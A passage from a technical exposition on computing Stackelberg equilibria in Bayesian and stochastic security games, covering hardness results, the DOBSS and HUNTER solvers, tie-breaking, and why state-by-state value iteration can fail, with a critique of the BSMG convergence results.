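| **Guard A** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 0.5 | −2, 1.5 |
| **Guard B** | −4, 2 | −2, 1.5 | −2, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The merged follower never chooses (B, A), because that always pays it 0.5, while (A, B) pays at least 1.

Merging the types makes the payoff matrix very large, because it needs a column for each of the merged follower's actions. With ten types and five actions each, there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, columns, and each extra type multiplies that number by five.

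### How hard the problem is

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard. Letchford showed that even a rough approximation is hard. Suppose there are $K$ types and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader much more than $1/K$ of the best possible payoff, even if each type has only two actions.

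The proof uses the classic hard problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly connected. Letchford builds a game with one follower type and one leader action for each of the network's $n$ points. The leader earns 1 if the follower cooperates and 0 if it refuses. The follower's payoffs are set so that a type cooperates only if the leader plays the action for that type's point with probability at least $1/n$ and the action for each neighboring point with a probability below $1/n$. The types that cooperate therefore always correspond to points with no direct connections between them, and finding the leader's best policy also finds the largest such set.

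A simple algorithm achieves the $1/K$ guarantee. The leader computes its best commitment against each type alone, evaluates each of these commitments against all the types, and keeps the one with the highest average payoff. In the two-target example, the candidates are $p = 3/4$, which is best against type 1, and $p = 1/3$, which is best against type 2. Their average payoffs against the mixture are −1.25 and −1.67, so the algorithm picks $p = 3/4$, which happens to be the optimum here.

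A leader with no prior might instead want the highest payoff it can guarantee against every type. Letchford proves that this is even harder. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish games where the leader can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 from games where it can guarantee only 0. Having many states also makes the problem harder. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues show in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games* that finding the best stationary policy is then NP-hard even against one type.

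These results describe the worst case, and some large games are easy. With few types, the number of combinations is manageable. If the leader has few actions, most combinations are impossible, as (B, A) was. With two leader actions, every policy is a point on a line from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$. A type with five actions switches between them at most four times along that line, so ten such types divide it into at most 41 intervals. The leader therefore has to solve at most 41 linear programs instead of nearly ten million.

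*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* extends this to any fixed number of leader actions. Its algorithm starts in one region of policies where every type's reply stays the same, then moves to neighboring regions by changing one type's reply at a time until it has visited them all. It solves one linear program in each region. The running time is polynomial if the number of leader actions is fixed, but grows exponentially with that number.

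### One program for all the types

Paruchuri and colleagues replaced the long list of linear programs with a single mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. They called the method DOBSS, for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver. It works with each type's own payoffs, $R^i_{kj}$ for the leader and $C^i_{kj}$ for type $i$, and has three sets of variables:

- $q^i_j$ is 1 if type $i$ replies with action $j$, and 0 otherwise.
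- $z^i_{kj}$ is the probability that the leader takes action $k$ and type $i$ replies with action $j$.
- $v^i$ is the expected payoff from type $i$'s best reply.

With $M$ standing for a large fixed number, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q,\,z,\,v}\quad & \sum_i \sum_k \sum_j \theta(i)\, R^i_{kj}\, z^i_{kj} && \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_k \sum_j z^i_{kj} = 1 && (1)\\
& \sum_j z^i_{kj} \le 1 && (2)\\
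& q^i_j \le \sum_k z^i_{kj} \le 1 && (3)\\
& \sum_j q^i_j = 1 && (4)\\
& 0 \le v^i - \sum_k C^i_{kj} \sum_h z^i_{kh} \le (1 - q^i_j)\, M && (5)\\
& \sum_j z^i_{kj} = \sum_j z^1_{kj} && (6)\\
& z^i_{kj} \in [0,1], \quad q^i_j \in \{0,1\}, \quad v^i \in \mathbb{R}. &&
\end{aligned}
$$

The objective is the leader's expected payoff, averaged over the types. The constraints apply to every type and action, and do the following:

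1. The probabilities for each type add up to 1.
2. No leader action has a probability above 1. (This already follows from the first constraint.)
3. If type $i$ replies with action $j$, all the probability for that type goes to outcomes with that reply.
4. Each type chooses exactly one reply.
5. The left-hand inequality makes $v^i$ at least as high as the payoff from any action. The right-hand one forces the chosen action to achieve $v^i$, because $1 - q^i_j$ is then 0. For the other actions, $M$ is too large for the limit to matter.
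6. The leader uses the same policy against every type.

The sum of $z^i_{kj}$ over $j$ gives the leader's policy $x_k$, so the program needs no separate variable for it. A more direct program would multiply $x_k$ by $q^i_j$, which would make the objective quadratic and the program harder to solve. Replacing each product with $z^i_{kj}$ makes the objective linear without changing the answer.

In the solution to the two-target example, type 1 attacks A and type 2 attacks B. For type 1, $z$ is 3/4 for "guard A, attack A" and 1/4 for "guard B, attack A". For type 2, it is 3/4 for "guard A, attack B" and 1/4 for "guard B, attack B". The best-reply payoffs are $v^1 = 0.75$ and $v^2 = 1.5$, and the objective is −1.25.

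DOBSS doesn't need the merged follower because each type responds to the leader independently of the other types. The merged follower's payoff is a weighted sum of the types' payoffs, so it is maximized exactly when every type with positive probability maximizes its own payoff. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal value. For ten types with five actions each, DOBSS has 50 binary variables, while the merged follower has 9,765,625 actions.

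Those 50 variables can still take 9,765,625 combinations of values, so DOBSS doesn't remove the exponential growth. It is faster in practice because a solver can rule out many combinations at once. In Paruchuri and colleagues' tests, a robot patrolled a few houses against up to 14 types of robber. With two houses and 14 types, solving every linear program separately took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older method could handle only five types within half an hour, while DOBSS handled 14 in under seven minutes. The software that scheduled patrols at Los Angeles International Airport used DOBSS.

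### Faster solvers

Solvers usually use branch and bound for mixed-integer programs. The solver first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program whose value is an upper bound on the true optimum. It then fixes the variables a few at a time and calculates a new bound for each choice. If a bound is no better than the best complete solution so far, the solver can skip every combination that includes that choice. It can skip more combinations when the bounds are closer to the true values.

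DOBSS has weak bounds. In the two-target example, fractional values allow half of each attacker to go to each target, and the program can then pair every attack with a guard who is already there. The resulting bound is 0, which says only that the leader can't do better than losing nothing. Letchford's version of the program drops $v^i$ and $M$ and requires instead that

$$\sum_k z^i_{kj}\,\big(C^i_{kj} - C^i_{kh}\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j, h.$$

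With this constraint, the first bound in the two-target example is exactly −1.25, so the solver doesn't need to search further. *A study of general and security Stackelberg game formulations* (Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues, 2019) ranks the existing programs by how tight these bounds are.

*Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) derives its bounds by solving smaller games with only some of the types. If an action is never a type's best reply when that type is alone, it can't be part of any solution to the full game. The results against single types also limit what the leader can earn against a combination of their actions. In the two-target example, the leader can get at most −1 if type 1 attacks A and at most −2.67 if type 2 attacks A, so (A, A) is worth at most −1.83. Once the solver has found −1.25 for (A, B), it can skip (A,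 A) and, for the same reason, (B, A).

With six types and 30 actions for each player, this method took 231 seconds on average, compared with about three and a half hours for DOBSS. It also solved games with 50 types and five actions in 55 minutes. The solver always has a solution and an upper bound, so it can stop when the solution's value is close enough to the bound. In one set of games with payoffs of up to 100, an exact solution took about 12 hours, while one guaranteed to be within 5 of the optimum took 52 minutes.

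*A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) improved on this with a solver called HUNTER. Its bounds represent each type's replies exactly and approximate only how the types' replies combine. HUNTER computes these bounds by solving a small problem for each type, reuses the results as it fixes more replies, and always explores the most promising branch next. It solved games with 50 types and five actions in 18 seconds. With 200 types, it took 19 minutes and examined about 5,300 nodes in a search tree with more than $10^{139}$ leaves.

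A solver that can handle hundreds of types can also handle uncertainty that isn't already divided into types. Yin and Tambe draw random samples of the players' payoffs, the leader's errors in carrying out its policy and the follower's errors in observing it. They treat each sample as a type. With five original types and 20 samples of each, HUNTER took just under four minutes.

Sometimes the leader has too many actions to list. Ten air marshals can cover 100 flights in about $10^{13}$ ways, according to Jain and colleagues. Their solver for such problems starts with a few schedules and adds others only if they would improve the solution. *Novel valid inequalities and branch-and-price for Stackelberg security games* uses the same general approach for a defender with a fixed budget, and reports that this approach needs less time and memory than the standard program. The paper also adds constraints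 that tighten the bounds.

The choice of method depends mostly on the size of the problem. If the leader has only a few actions, going through the regions one by one is simple and exact. Otherwise, a mixed-integer program with tight bounds is a sensible starting point, and a modeller who doesn't need the exact optimum can stop the solver early.

### When the follower is indifferent

The leader's payoff of −1.25 in the two-target example depends on type 1 attacking A, although type 1 is indifferent between A and B at $p = 3/4$. If $p$ is 0.76, type 1 strictly prefers B and the leader's payoff falls to −1.52.

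Such ties are common because a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of allowed policies, and at most corners some type has more than one best reply. DOBSS breaks ties in the leader's favor, since it chooses the replies and the policy together to maximize the leader's payoff.

The leader can usually justify this by moving slightly away from the tie, as long as it moves in the right direction. Rounding $p$ down to 0.74 lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.01, but rounding up to 0.76 lowers it by 0.27.

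This works only if some nearby policy makes every type strictly prefer the reply the leader wants. Suppose an attacker can also choose between two warehouses that the guard can't reach. Both are worth 5 to the attacker, but the leader loses 1 if the attacker picks the first and 10 if it picks the second. No policy can affect that choice, and a strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the attacker picks the first. The same problem arises if two types are indifferent at the same policy and every small change that makes one of them prefer the reply the leader wants makes the other prefer a different reply.

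Moving slightly may also not be enough if the leader can't carry out its policy precisely. Suppose the true value of $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.05 of the planned value, and the attacker sees the true value. On average, a leader that aims for 0.75 gets −1.41, because type 1 attacks B half the time, while one that aims for 0.70 gets −1.30.

In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, followers instead break ties against the leader. In the two-target example, $p = 3/4$ then gives the leader only −1.5. The leader can get as close to −1.25 as it likes by choosing $p$ just below 3/4, but no policy achieves it, so no weak equilibrium exists. The warehouse example does have a weak equilibrium, in which the leader loses 10.

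*Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) recommends considering both the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, since they give the highest and lowest payoffs the leader could get depending on how ties are broken. With one follower of a known type, the leader can compute either result in polynomial time, but the pessimistic one requires a much more complicated method.

A simpler check is to require each type to prefer its assigned reply by some small margin. In the two-target example, a margin of 0.04 gives $p = 0.74$ and a payoff of −1.26. If the leader's payoff barely changes, as here, then assuming that ties break in the leader's favor was harmless. In the warehouse example, no policy meets even the smallest margin, so the result depends on the attacker breaking ties in the leader's favor, which the leader can't enforce.

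## Extending the solution across states, and when this fails

A one-state solver finds the leader's best policy when nothing comes afterwards. If the game continues, the leader also needs to know what each possible next state is worth. The leader can estimate these values, add them to the payoffs and solve each state as a one-step game, then use the solutions to update the estimates and repeat until the values settle. This is value iteration, a standard method for planning problems with a single decision-maker. When a leader and a follower have different interests, it can settle on a poor policy or never settle.

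### Solving one state at a time

Let $V(s)$ be the leader's current estimate of the value of state $s$, and let $V^i(s)$ be the estimate for type $i$. If the leader takes action $k$ and type $i$ takes action $j$, the payoffs in the stage game are

$$R^i_{kj}(s) = U^{\mathcal D}(s,k,j) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau^i(s,k,j,s')\,V(s'), \qquad C^i_{kj}(s) = U^i(s,k,j) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau^i(s,k,j,s')\,V^i(s').$$

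Value iteration then works as follows:

1. Set every value to 0.
2. Build the stage game for each state from the current values.
3. Solve each stage game with a one-state solver, and record what the leader and each type expect to get.
4. Use these results as the new values and go back to step 2. Stop when the values barely change.

The two-target example can illustrate the method if we give it two states, defined by which target the guard covered last. Moving the guard to the other target subtracts 2 from the leader's payoff. The discount factor is 0.8, the two types are equally likely, and the type is redrawn at every step. The leader now chooses two probabilities of guarding A, one for each state.

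The attackers can't affect where the guard goes next, so they reply as in the one-step game: type 1 attacks A if $p \le 3/4$, and type 2 attacks B if $p \ge 1/3$. For $p$ between these limits, the leader's expected payoffs in the two stage games are

$$\text{after A:}\quad p - 2 - 2(1-p) + 0.8\,[\,pV(A) + (1-p)V(B)\,],$$
$$\text{after B:}\quad p - 2 - 2p + 0.8\,[\,pV(A) + (1-p)V(B)\,].$$

In the first round both values are 0. After A, the payoff rises with $p$, so the leader chooses $p = 3/4$ and gets −1.75. After B, the payoff falls with $p$, so the leader chooses $p = 1/3$ and gets −2.33. Lowering $p$ below 1/3 would make switching less likely, but type 2 would then attack A as well.

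| Round | $p$ after A | $p$ after B | Value after A | Value after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 | −1.75 | −2.33 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/3 | −3.27 | −4.04 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | −4.52 | −5.36 |
| 10 | 3/4 | 1/3 | −8.55 | −9.43 |
| Limit | 3/4 | 1/3 | −9.625 | −10.5 |

The policy is right from the first round, but the values take 31 rounds to get within 0.01 of the limit. At the limit, starting at A is worth 0.875 more than starting at B, or 0.7 after discounting. This advantage is too small to justify moving the guard from B to A, because after B, raising $p$ by 0.1 reduces the expected damage by 0.1 and improves the leader's future position by 0.07, but loses 0.2 to switching.

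A leader that had to use the same probability in both states would choose $p = 3/4$ and get −9.75 starting from A and −10.75 starting from B. It would do worse because it would move the guard away from B, and take the penalty for doing so, three quarters of the time instead of one third.

### The best stationary policy may not be the best policy

A stationary policy cannot punish or reward the follower for what it did earlier. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) originally claimed that this never matters, because every discounted game has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in stationary policies. They withdrew that theorem in a corrected version after Vincent Conitzer gave them a counterexample.

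The game in the counterexample passes through three states in a fixed order, whatever the players do. Only one player's action matters in each of the first two states, and nothing happens after the game reaches the third. The table uses 1,000 for what Vorobeychik and Singh describe as an arbitrarily large number, and 1 for a small one.

| State | Action | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follower plays Left | −1,000 | 1 |
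| 1 | Follower plays Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Leader plays Up | 0 | −1,000 |
| 2 | Leader plays Down | 0 | 0 |

If the leader's policy is stationary, its action in state 2 can't depend on what the follower did in state 1. The follower therefore loses nothing later by playing Left, so it plays Left and the leader gets −1,000. Now suppose the leader commits to playing Up in state 2 if the follower played Left, and Down otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, Left gives the follower 1 − 800 = −799, so it plays Right and the leader gets 0. Raising the 1,000 widens the gap between this policy and the best stationary one without limit.

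Vorobeychik and Singh identify two mistakes in their original proof. They had assumed that there is always a single policy that is best from every state. They had also reasoned backwards from later states to earlier ones, which ignores the effect of the leader's later actions on the follower's earlier choices. The theorem remains true for team games, in which both players have the same payoffs and discount factor.

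The threat works only because the follower in state 1 is still there in state 2. An attacker that acts once and never returns cares only about the leader's current probabilities, so the leader can't influence it by promising to do something later. Against a stream of such attackers, the leader faces an ordinary planning problem in which each mixed strategy has a predictable result, and the best stationary policy does as well as any other policy. A BSMG, however, assumes that each type plans as if it will attack at every later step.

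A modeller might try to keep the policy stationary by including the follower's last action in the state. State 2 would become two states, one reached by Left and the other by Right, and the leader could play Up in the first and Down in the second. But the follower would now affect which state comes next, and this creates new problems for value iteration.

### Finding the best policy is hard

Finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard even against one type of follower. Letchford and colleagues prove this for any discount factor above zero, and show that the problem is still NP-hard if the leader remembers a fixed number of steps or remembers everything. They have no hardness result for a leader that remembers everything and can also send the follower signals during play, but they offer a method for solving that case approximately.

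The proof for stationary policies uses the classic hard problem of setting each of several variables to true or false so that every statement on a list holds. A typical statement is "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". The game starts with a statement picked at random. The follower then chooses whether to cooperate with the leader, and its expected gain depends on what the leader has promised to do in a later state that belongs to one of the variables. A promise to reward the follower there stands for "true", and a promise not to stands for "false". The leader gets its full payoff from a statement only if at least one of these promises makes the statement hold.

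A stationary leader must make the same promise about a variable whichever statement came first, so it can get its full payoff from every statement only if a single set of truth values satisfies them all. Adding a few empty steps before each variable's state extends the proof to leaders with limited memory, because they will have forgotten the statement by the time they reach that state.

A leader with unlimited memory could make a different promise after each statement, so Letchford and colleagues use a different problem for this case. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight is within a limit. In the corresponding game, the leader can threaten the follower over each item. Each threat raises the leader's payoff by the item's value and lowers the follower's payoff by its weight. If the threats together lower the follower's payoff by more than the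 limit, the follower refuses to play. The leader's best set of threats therefore corresponds to the best set of items.

In both proofs, the follower's choices help determine the next state, so the proofs don't rule out a fast method for games in which only the leader affects the next state.

### There may be no single best stationary policy

A planning problem with one decision-maker always has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a leader may have no such policy. A small example appears in Kudo and Akimoto (2025), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, who credit it to a seminar talk by Alain Jean-Marie and colleagues. There are two states with the same rules. In each one, the leader can be lenient or strict:

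- If the leader is lenient, the follower can stay, which gives the leader 1 and the follower 0, or move to the other state, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 1.
- If the leader is strict, the follower loses 2 and has to move to the other state, while the leader gets 0.

(The last two amounts for the follower are illustrative; the example works for other numbers too.)

The leader wants the follower to stay put. With a discount factor of 0.8, it can do this by being lenient in one state and strict in the other. A follower that left the lenient state would gain 1 immediately but lose 1.6, after discounting, at the next step. Under this policy, the leader gets a total of 5 if the game starts in the lenient state and 4 if it starts in the strict one. To get 5 from both starting states, it would have to be lenient in both, but then the follower would keep moving and the leader would get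 nothing. The leader should therefore be lenient in the starting state and strict in the other, so no stationary policy is best for both starting states.

Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) prove in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* that there is a best stationary policy for any given starting state. They reserve the term "stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium" for a policy that is best from every starting state.

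### Stage-by-stage solutions can be wrong

Bucarey and colleagues also show that even when a stationary equilibrium exists, solving the game one state at a time may not find it. Their example has two states, here called Start and End, and the players never leave End once they reach it. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| State | Leader | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 |
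|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Harsh | −1, −2, then End | −2, −2, then End |
| **Start** | Mild | 0, 1, then Start again | 1, 1, then End |
| **End** | Generous | −1, −2 | −2, 1 |
| **End** | Selfish | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

In End, the leader's best action is to be selfish. The follower gets 0 either way, so it breaks the tie in the leader's favor and the leader earns 2 a step. The leader therefore wants to reach End. But if the leader is always mild in Start, the follower will stay there forever, collecting 1 a step while the leader gets nothing.

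The leader can persuade the follower to leave in two ways. It can be harsh in Start a third of the time, so that the follower expects (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(1) = 0 from each step there and has no reason to stay. Or it can promise to be generous in End, which gives the follower 1 a step but costs the leader 2 a step. What happens depends on the leader's discount factor, provided the follower gives the future at least some weight:

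| Leader's discount factor | Stationary equilibrium | Stage-by-stage solution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | None | Exists |
| Between 1/5 and 1/3 | Exists | Exists, but is different |
| Above 1/3 | Exists | None, and value iteration cycles forever |

An impatient leader that begins in Start prefers to promise generosity, since it cares little about the later loss. A leader that begins in End would never make that promise, so no single policy is best from every starting state. A more patient leader prefers to be harsh a third of the time.

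With a discount factor of 1/4, for example, the leader gets 0.67 from Start in the stationary equilibrium, but 0 in the stage-by-stage solution, where it is always mild. When the leader solves the stage game for Start, it assumes that the follower will earn 1 at every later step if it stays. Being harsh at the current step doesn't change that, and it doesn't make leaving more attractive, because the follower loses 2 whichever action it chooses. The leader therefore has no reason to be harsh in the stage game. But a policy of being harsh a third of the time would also apply at every later step, which removes the follower's reason to stay.

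The leader could do better still with a policy that changes over time. If the leader is mild at the first step and switches to the equilibrium policy afterwards, the follower would gain nothing by staying for the second step. It therefore leaves immediately, and the leader gets 1.67.

Bucarey and colleagues give another example in which the stationary equilibrium and the stage-by-stage solution exist and are identical, but value iteration starting from zero fails to find this shared solution. In a further example, the method converges to the equilibrium even though none of their conditions for convergence hold. Running the method therefore doesn't show whether it can be trusted, even if it converges.

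The paper demonstrates this with a patrol game in which a defender and an attacker move around a network of ten locations. It compares the policy found by value iteration with a short-sighted one that ignores the future. The table shows the defender's average value over all states.

| Network | Attacker ignores the future: value iteration | Attacker ignores the future: short-sighted policy | Attacker's discount factor is 0.9: value iteration | Attacker's discount factor is 0.9: short-sighted policy |
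|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cycle** | 9.96 | 8.38 | −17.67 | 6.77 |
| **Line** | 9.07 | 6.69 | −14.10 | 4.94 |
| **T-shape** | 10.62 | 8.13 | −12.96 | 6.14 |
| **Fully connected** | 89.60 | 89.60 | 89.60 | 89.60 |

Value iteration converged in every case. On three of the four networks, the resulting policy helped the defender when the attacker ignored the future, but was far worse than not planning ahead when the attacker was patient.

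### When value iteration is guaranteed to work

Bucarey and colleagues prove that a stationary equilibrium exists, and that value iteration finds it, if the follower's best reply in each state doesn't depend on what it expects to earn later. They show that this requires one of two conditions:

- **The follower is myopic**, meaning that its discount factor is zero.
- **Transitions are leader-controlled**, so the follower can't affect the next state.

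Their proof is for a single follower type, but it extends to several types that are redrawn at every step. Take the leader-controlled case, and write $\tau(s' \mid s,k)$ for the probability of moving to $s'$ when the leader takes action $k$. Let $R_i(s,x)$ be the set of actions that give type $i$ its highest immediate payoff against the mixed strategy $x$. One round of value iteration replaces the leader's values $V$ with

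$$(TV)(s) = \max_x \sum_i \theta_s(i) \max_{j \in R_i(s,x)} \sum_k x_k \Big[ U^{\mathcal D}(s,k,j) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,k)\, V(s') \Big].$$

The inner maximum breaks ties in the leader's favor. The proof has four steps:

1. **The replies are fixed.** Type $i$'s expected future payoff is the same whatever it does now, so $R_i(s,x)$ depends only on immediate payoffs and not on anyone's estimated values.
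2. **Future values are discounted.** Suppose two estimates, $V$ and $W$, differ by at most $\delta$ in every state. For any given $x$ and any given replies, the leader's expected payoffs under the two estimates then differ by at most $\gamma\delta$.
3. **The maxima are just as close.** By step 1, the leader chooses from the same combinations of policies and replies under both estimates. If two functions on the same set never differ by more than $\gamma\delta$, their maxima don't either. Therefore
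$$\max_s |(TV)(s) - (TW)(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |V(s) - W(s)|.$$
4. **The values converge.** An operation that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one set of values $V^*$ satisfies $TV^* = V^*$, and value iteration converges to it from any starting point.

The values $V^*$ belong to the best stationary policy. Let $V^x$ be the values of any stationary policy $x$. Choosing the best action in each state can't do worse than following $x$, so $TV^x \ge V^x$. Raising the values never lowers the result of $T$, so applying $T$ repeatedly never decreases them, and they converge to $V^*$. This means no stationary policy has a higher value than $V^*$ from any state. The policy that achieves the maximum in every state has the values $V^*$.

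If the follower can affect the next state, steps 1 and 3 fail. The follower's reply then depends on its own estimated values, and a small change in those estimates can make it switch actions, which may greatly change the leader's payoff.

The number of types makes no difference because $V(s')$ is already an average over the types the leader might face next. If the prior is the same in every state, a stationary policy is worth the same against a persistent type as against redrawn types, so value iteration also finds the best stationary policy against a persistent type.

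The same proof works for myopic followers, even if their actions affect the next state. A BSMG requires leader and follower to have the same discount factor, which would make the leader myopic too, but the proof doesn't need the two to be equal. A modeller who expects each attacker to act only once can therefore set the followers' discount factor to zero and keep the leader's at 0.8.

If the update is a contraction, the leader can also use the size of the last change to decide when to stop. Bucarey and colleagues show that if no value changed by more than $\varepsilon$ in the last round, the resulting policy is within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the best one. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.08.

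Policy iteration also converges under these conditions and is often quicker than value iteration. It calculates the full value of the current policy and then improves the policy in every state, rather than updating the values a little at a time. In the two-state example, suppose the leader starts with $p = 3/4$ in both states, which is worth −9.75 and −10.75. Solving the stage games with these values gives $p = 3/4$ after A and $p = 1/3$ after B, so the leader finds the best policy in a single improvement. Bucarey and colleagues found policy iteration faster on all their patrol games.

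### What this means for the original BSMG results

Sengupta and Kambhampati present two results that rely on solving a BSMG one state at a time. Lemma 2 links the equilibrium of the whole game to the equilibria of the stage games. According to Proposition 1, their learning algorithm converges to the equilibrium. Bucarey and colleagues don't discuss BSMGs, so the following assessment is an unpublished analysis based on their results.

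Lemma 2 in the main text states that an equilibrium of the BSMG is also an equilibrium of the stage game in every state, and the appendix version adds the converse. Both directions are false in general. A BSMG with one follower type is an ordinary leader-follower Markov game, so the game with Start and End is a counterexample if both players have a discount factor of 1/4.

In that game's stationary equilibrium, the leader is harsh in Start a third of the time and gets 0.67. But in the stage game built from the equilibrium values, always being mild would give it 1.67, so the equilibrium of the whole game is not an equilibrium of the stage game. Always being mild in Start is part of a stage-by-stage solution, but it gives the leader 0 in the whole game.

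Sengupta and Kambhampati argue by contradiction that if the leader's policy were not optimal in some stage game, the leader could gain by switching to a better one in that state. They overlook that changing the policy in one state also changes what the follower expects to earn there, which may change its replies in that state and others. In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) prove that such an improvement can destroy an equilibrium even when the leader calculates the follower's long-term values correctly.

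**Proposition 1.** To prove convergence, Sengupta and Kambhampati try to show that each update is a contraction, first for the followers' values and then for the leader's. In the first part, they write type $i$'s value in the next state as

$$\max_x Q^i\big(s', x, R^i(x)\big),$$

where $Q^i$ is the type's expected total payoff and $R^i(x)$ is its best reply. This takes the maximum over the leader's policy, as if the leader chose the policy that suits the follower best. The correct value is $Q^i(s', x^*, R^i(x^*))$, where $x^*$ is the policy that is best for the leader. In the one-step two-target example, the formula would give type 1 a value of 3, because the leader would leave A unguarded. Type 1 actually gets 0.75.

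With the correct expression, the followers' values need not contract. In the two-state example, the leader's choice after B depends on how much more A is worth than B. The leader chooses $p = 1/3$ if the difference is 1.24 and $p = 3/4$ if it is 1.26. A change of 0.02 in the leader's values therefore reduces type 1's immediate payoff from 2 to 0.75, whereas a contraction with a discount factor of 0.8 would allow a change of at most 0.016.

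The second part of the proof compares the leader's payoffs under two sets of estimates but uses the same follower replies for both. This is justified if the replies depend only on known immediate payoffs, as they do in step 1. If the followers can affect the next state, different estimates may lead to different replies.

Much of the result survives when transitions are leader-controlled:

| Claim | In general | With leader-controlled transitions |
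|---|---|---|
| Each type has a deterministic best reply to a stationary policy | True | True |
| A stationary equilibrium exists | Can fail | True |
| It is the same as an equilibrium of every stage game (Lemma 2) | Can fail in both directions | True |
| Value iteration with known payoffs finds it | Can fail | True |
| The learning algorithm converges to it (Proposition 1) | Can fail | True for the leader's values under extra conditions |
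| The best stationary policy is the best policy of any kind | Can fail | Can fail, unless each attacker acts only once |

Learning requires the extra conditions because the algorithm has to estimate the followers' payoffs. At the leader's best policy, some type is usually indifferent between two actions, so even a tiny error can change that type's predicted reply. One remedy is to predict replies from the followers' immediate payoffs alone, which are all that matter when followers can't affect the next state. Standard arguments for this kind of learning then apply to the leader's values if the algorithm keeps trying every action and small errors in the followers' payoffs have only small effects on the leader's. The warehouse example in the previous section doesn't meet the last condition, because the leader's payoff there depends entirely on how the attacker breaks a tie.

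Of Sengupta and Kambhampati's two experiments, the corrected result covers the web application but not the cloud network, where attackers can change the state.

### Methods for followers who affect the next state

Value iteration still works if there is only one type of follower and the players' payoffs are exact opposites. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2022) proves that such games have stationary equilibria and that value iteration finds them in polynomial time. The result doesn't extend to a BSMG with several types, even if each type's immediate gain is the leader's loss. Each type expects to be the attacker at every later step, while the leader averages over the types, so a type's total value is no longer the exact opposite of the leader's.

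For other payoffs, a modeller can fix the probabilities of the starting states and search directly for the best stationary policy. Vorobeychik and Singh write this as a single optimization problem whose unknowns are the leader's probabilities, the follower's reply in each state and both players' values. The problem is hard because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values, so they also give an approximate version that restricts the leader to a fixed list of probabilities. This version is a mixed-integer linear program.

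In Bucarey and colleagues' small examples, the exact version found the stationary equilibrium whenever one existed. Otherwise, its answer depended on the weights on the starting states. The solver ran out of memory on their patrol games, the smallest of which had 52 states.

Kudo and Akimoto instead improve the leader's policy step by step. Before accepting a new policy, their algorithm works out the follower's best reply to the whole policy, not just to the change in one state. It then calculates what the leader would get by following the new policy for one step, against that reply, and receiving the old policy's value afterwards. They prove that if this is at least the old policy's value in every state, then so is the value of switching permanently.

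With this test, the leader would abandon the stage-by-stage solution in the game with Start and End. Suppose the leader is always mild in Start and considers switching to being harsh a third of the time. The follower's best reply to the new policy, with ties broken in the leader's favor, is to leave. The leader then expects 0 at the first step and 0.67 from End after discounting, which is better than the 0 it gets now, so it accepts the change.

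There may be no policy that is best from every state, so Kudo and Akimoto aim for a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other policy is better from one state without being worse from another. In the game with lenient and strict states, any policy that is lenient in one state and strict in the other is Pareto-optimal. Their algorithm always converges, and no step makes the leader worse off, but they can guarantee a Pareto-optimal result only for a leader that ignores the future. The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities and the follower's best replies, and it may have to search a very large set of policies at each step.

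Dibangoye and colleagues allow policies that depend on history. For each possible follower plan, their method records the probabilities of the histories that this plan and the leader's plan could have produced so far. From these it can calculate what both players have earned. It determines which plan the follower would choose only after the leader's plan is complete. This avoids the error in stage-by-stage solutions, which settle the follower's reply too early. They prove that planning over these collections of history probabilities, called credible sets, preserves the leader's best value over a fixed number of steps.

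An exact solution would still take too long for most games, so Dibangoye and colleagues work with a sample of credible sets and give a bound on the resulting error. They tested the method on five games, with a limit of ten minutes:

- **Conitzer's counterexample:** Over three steps, the method found a policy worth 0 to the leader, while the best policy that ignored history was worth −1,000.
- **The centipede game:** Two players take turns to end the game or let a shared pot grow. Over six steps, the leader got 4.67 with the new method and 1 with backward induction, which solves the last step first. A version of the new method that ignored history also got 4.67, so the improvement came from handling the follower's replies correctly.
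- **Games with shared or opposed interests:** In the other three games, all the methods that finished gave the leader the same value. Remembering history could be expensive, however. In one cooperative game with six steps, the full method took 209 seconds and the version without history took 0.6 seconds.

*Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games*, by He, Liu and Chen, studies a leader with a large population of followers, such as a utility that sets electricity prices for many households. They approximate the households as a continuous population and learn a stationary equilibrium.

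Vorobeychik and Singh, Kudo and Akimoto, and Dibangoye and colleagues all assume the leader knows the follower's payoffs. To use their methods for a BSMG, a modeller would have to calculate a separate reply for each type and average the leader's payoff over the prior at every step.

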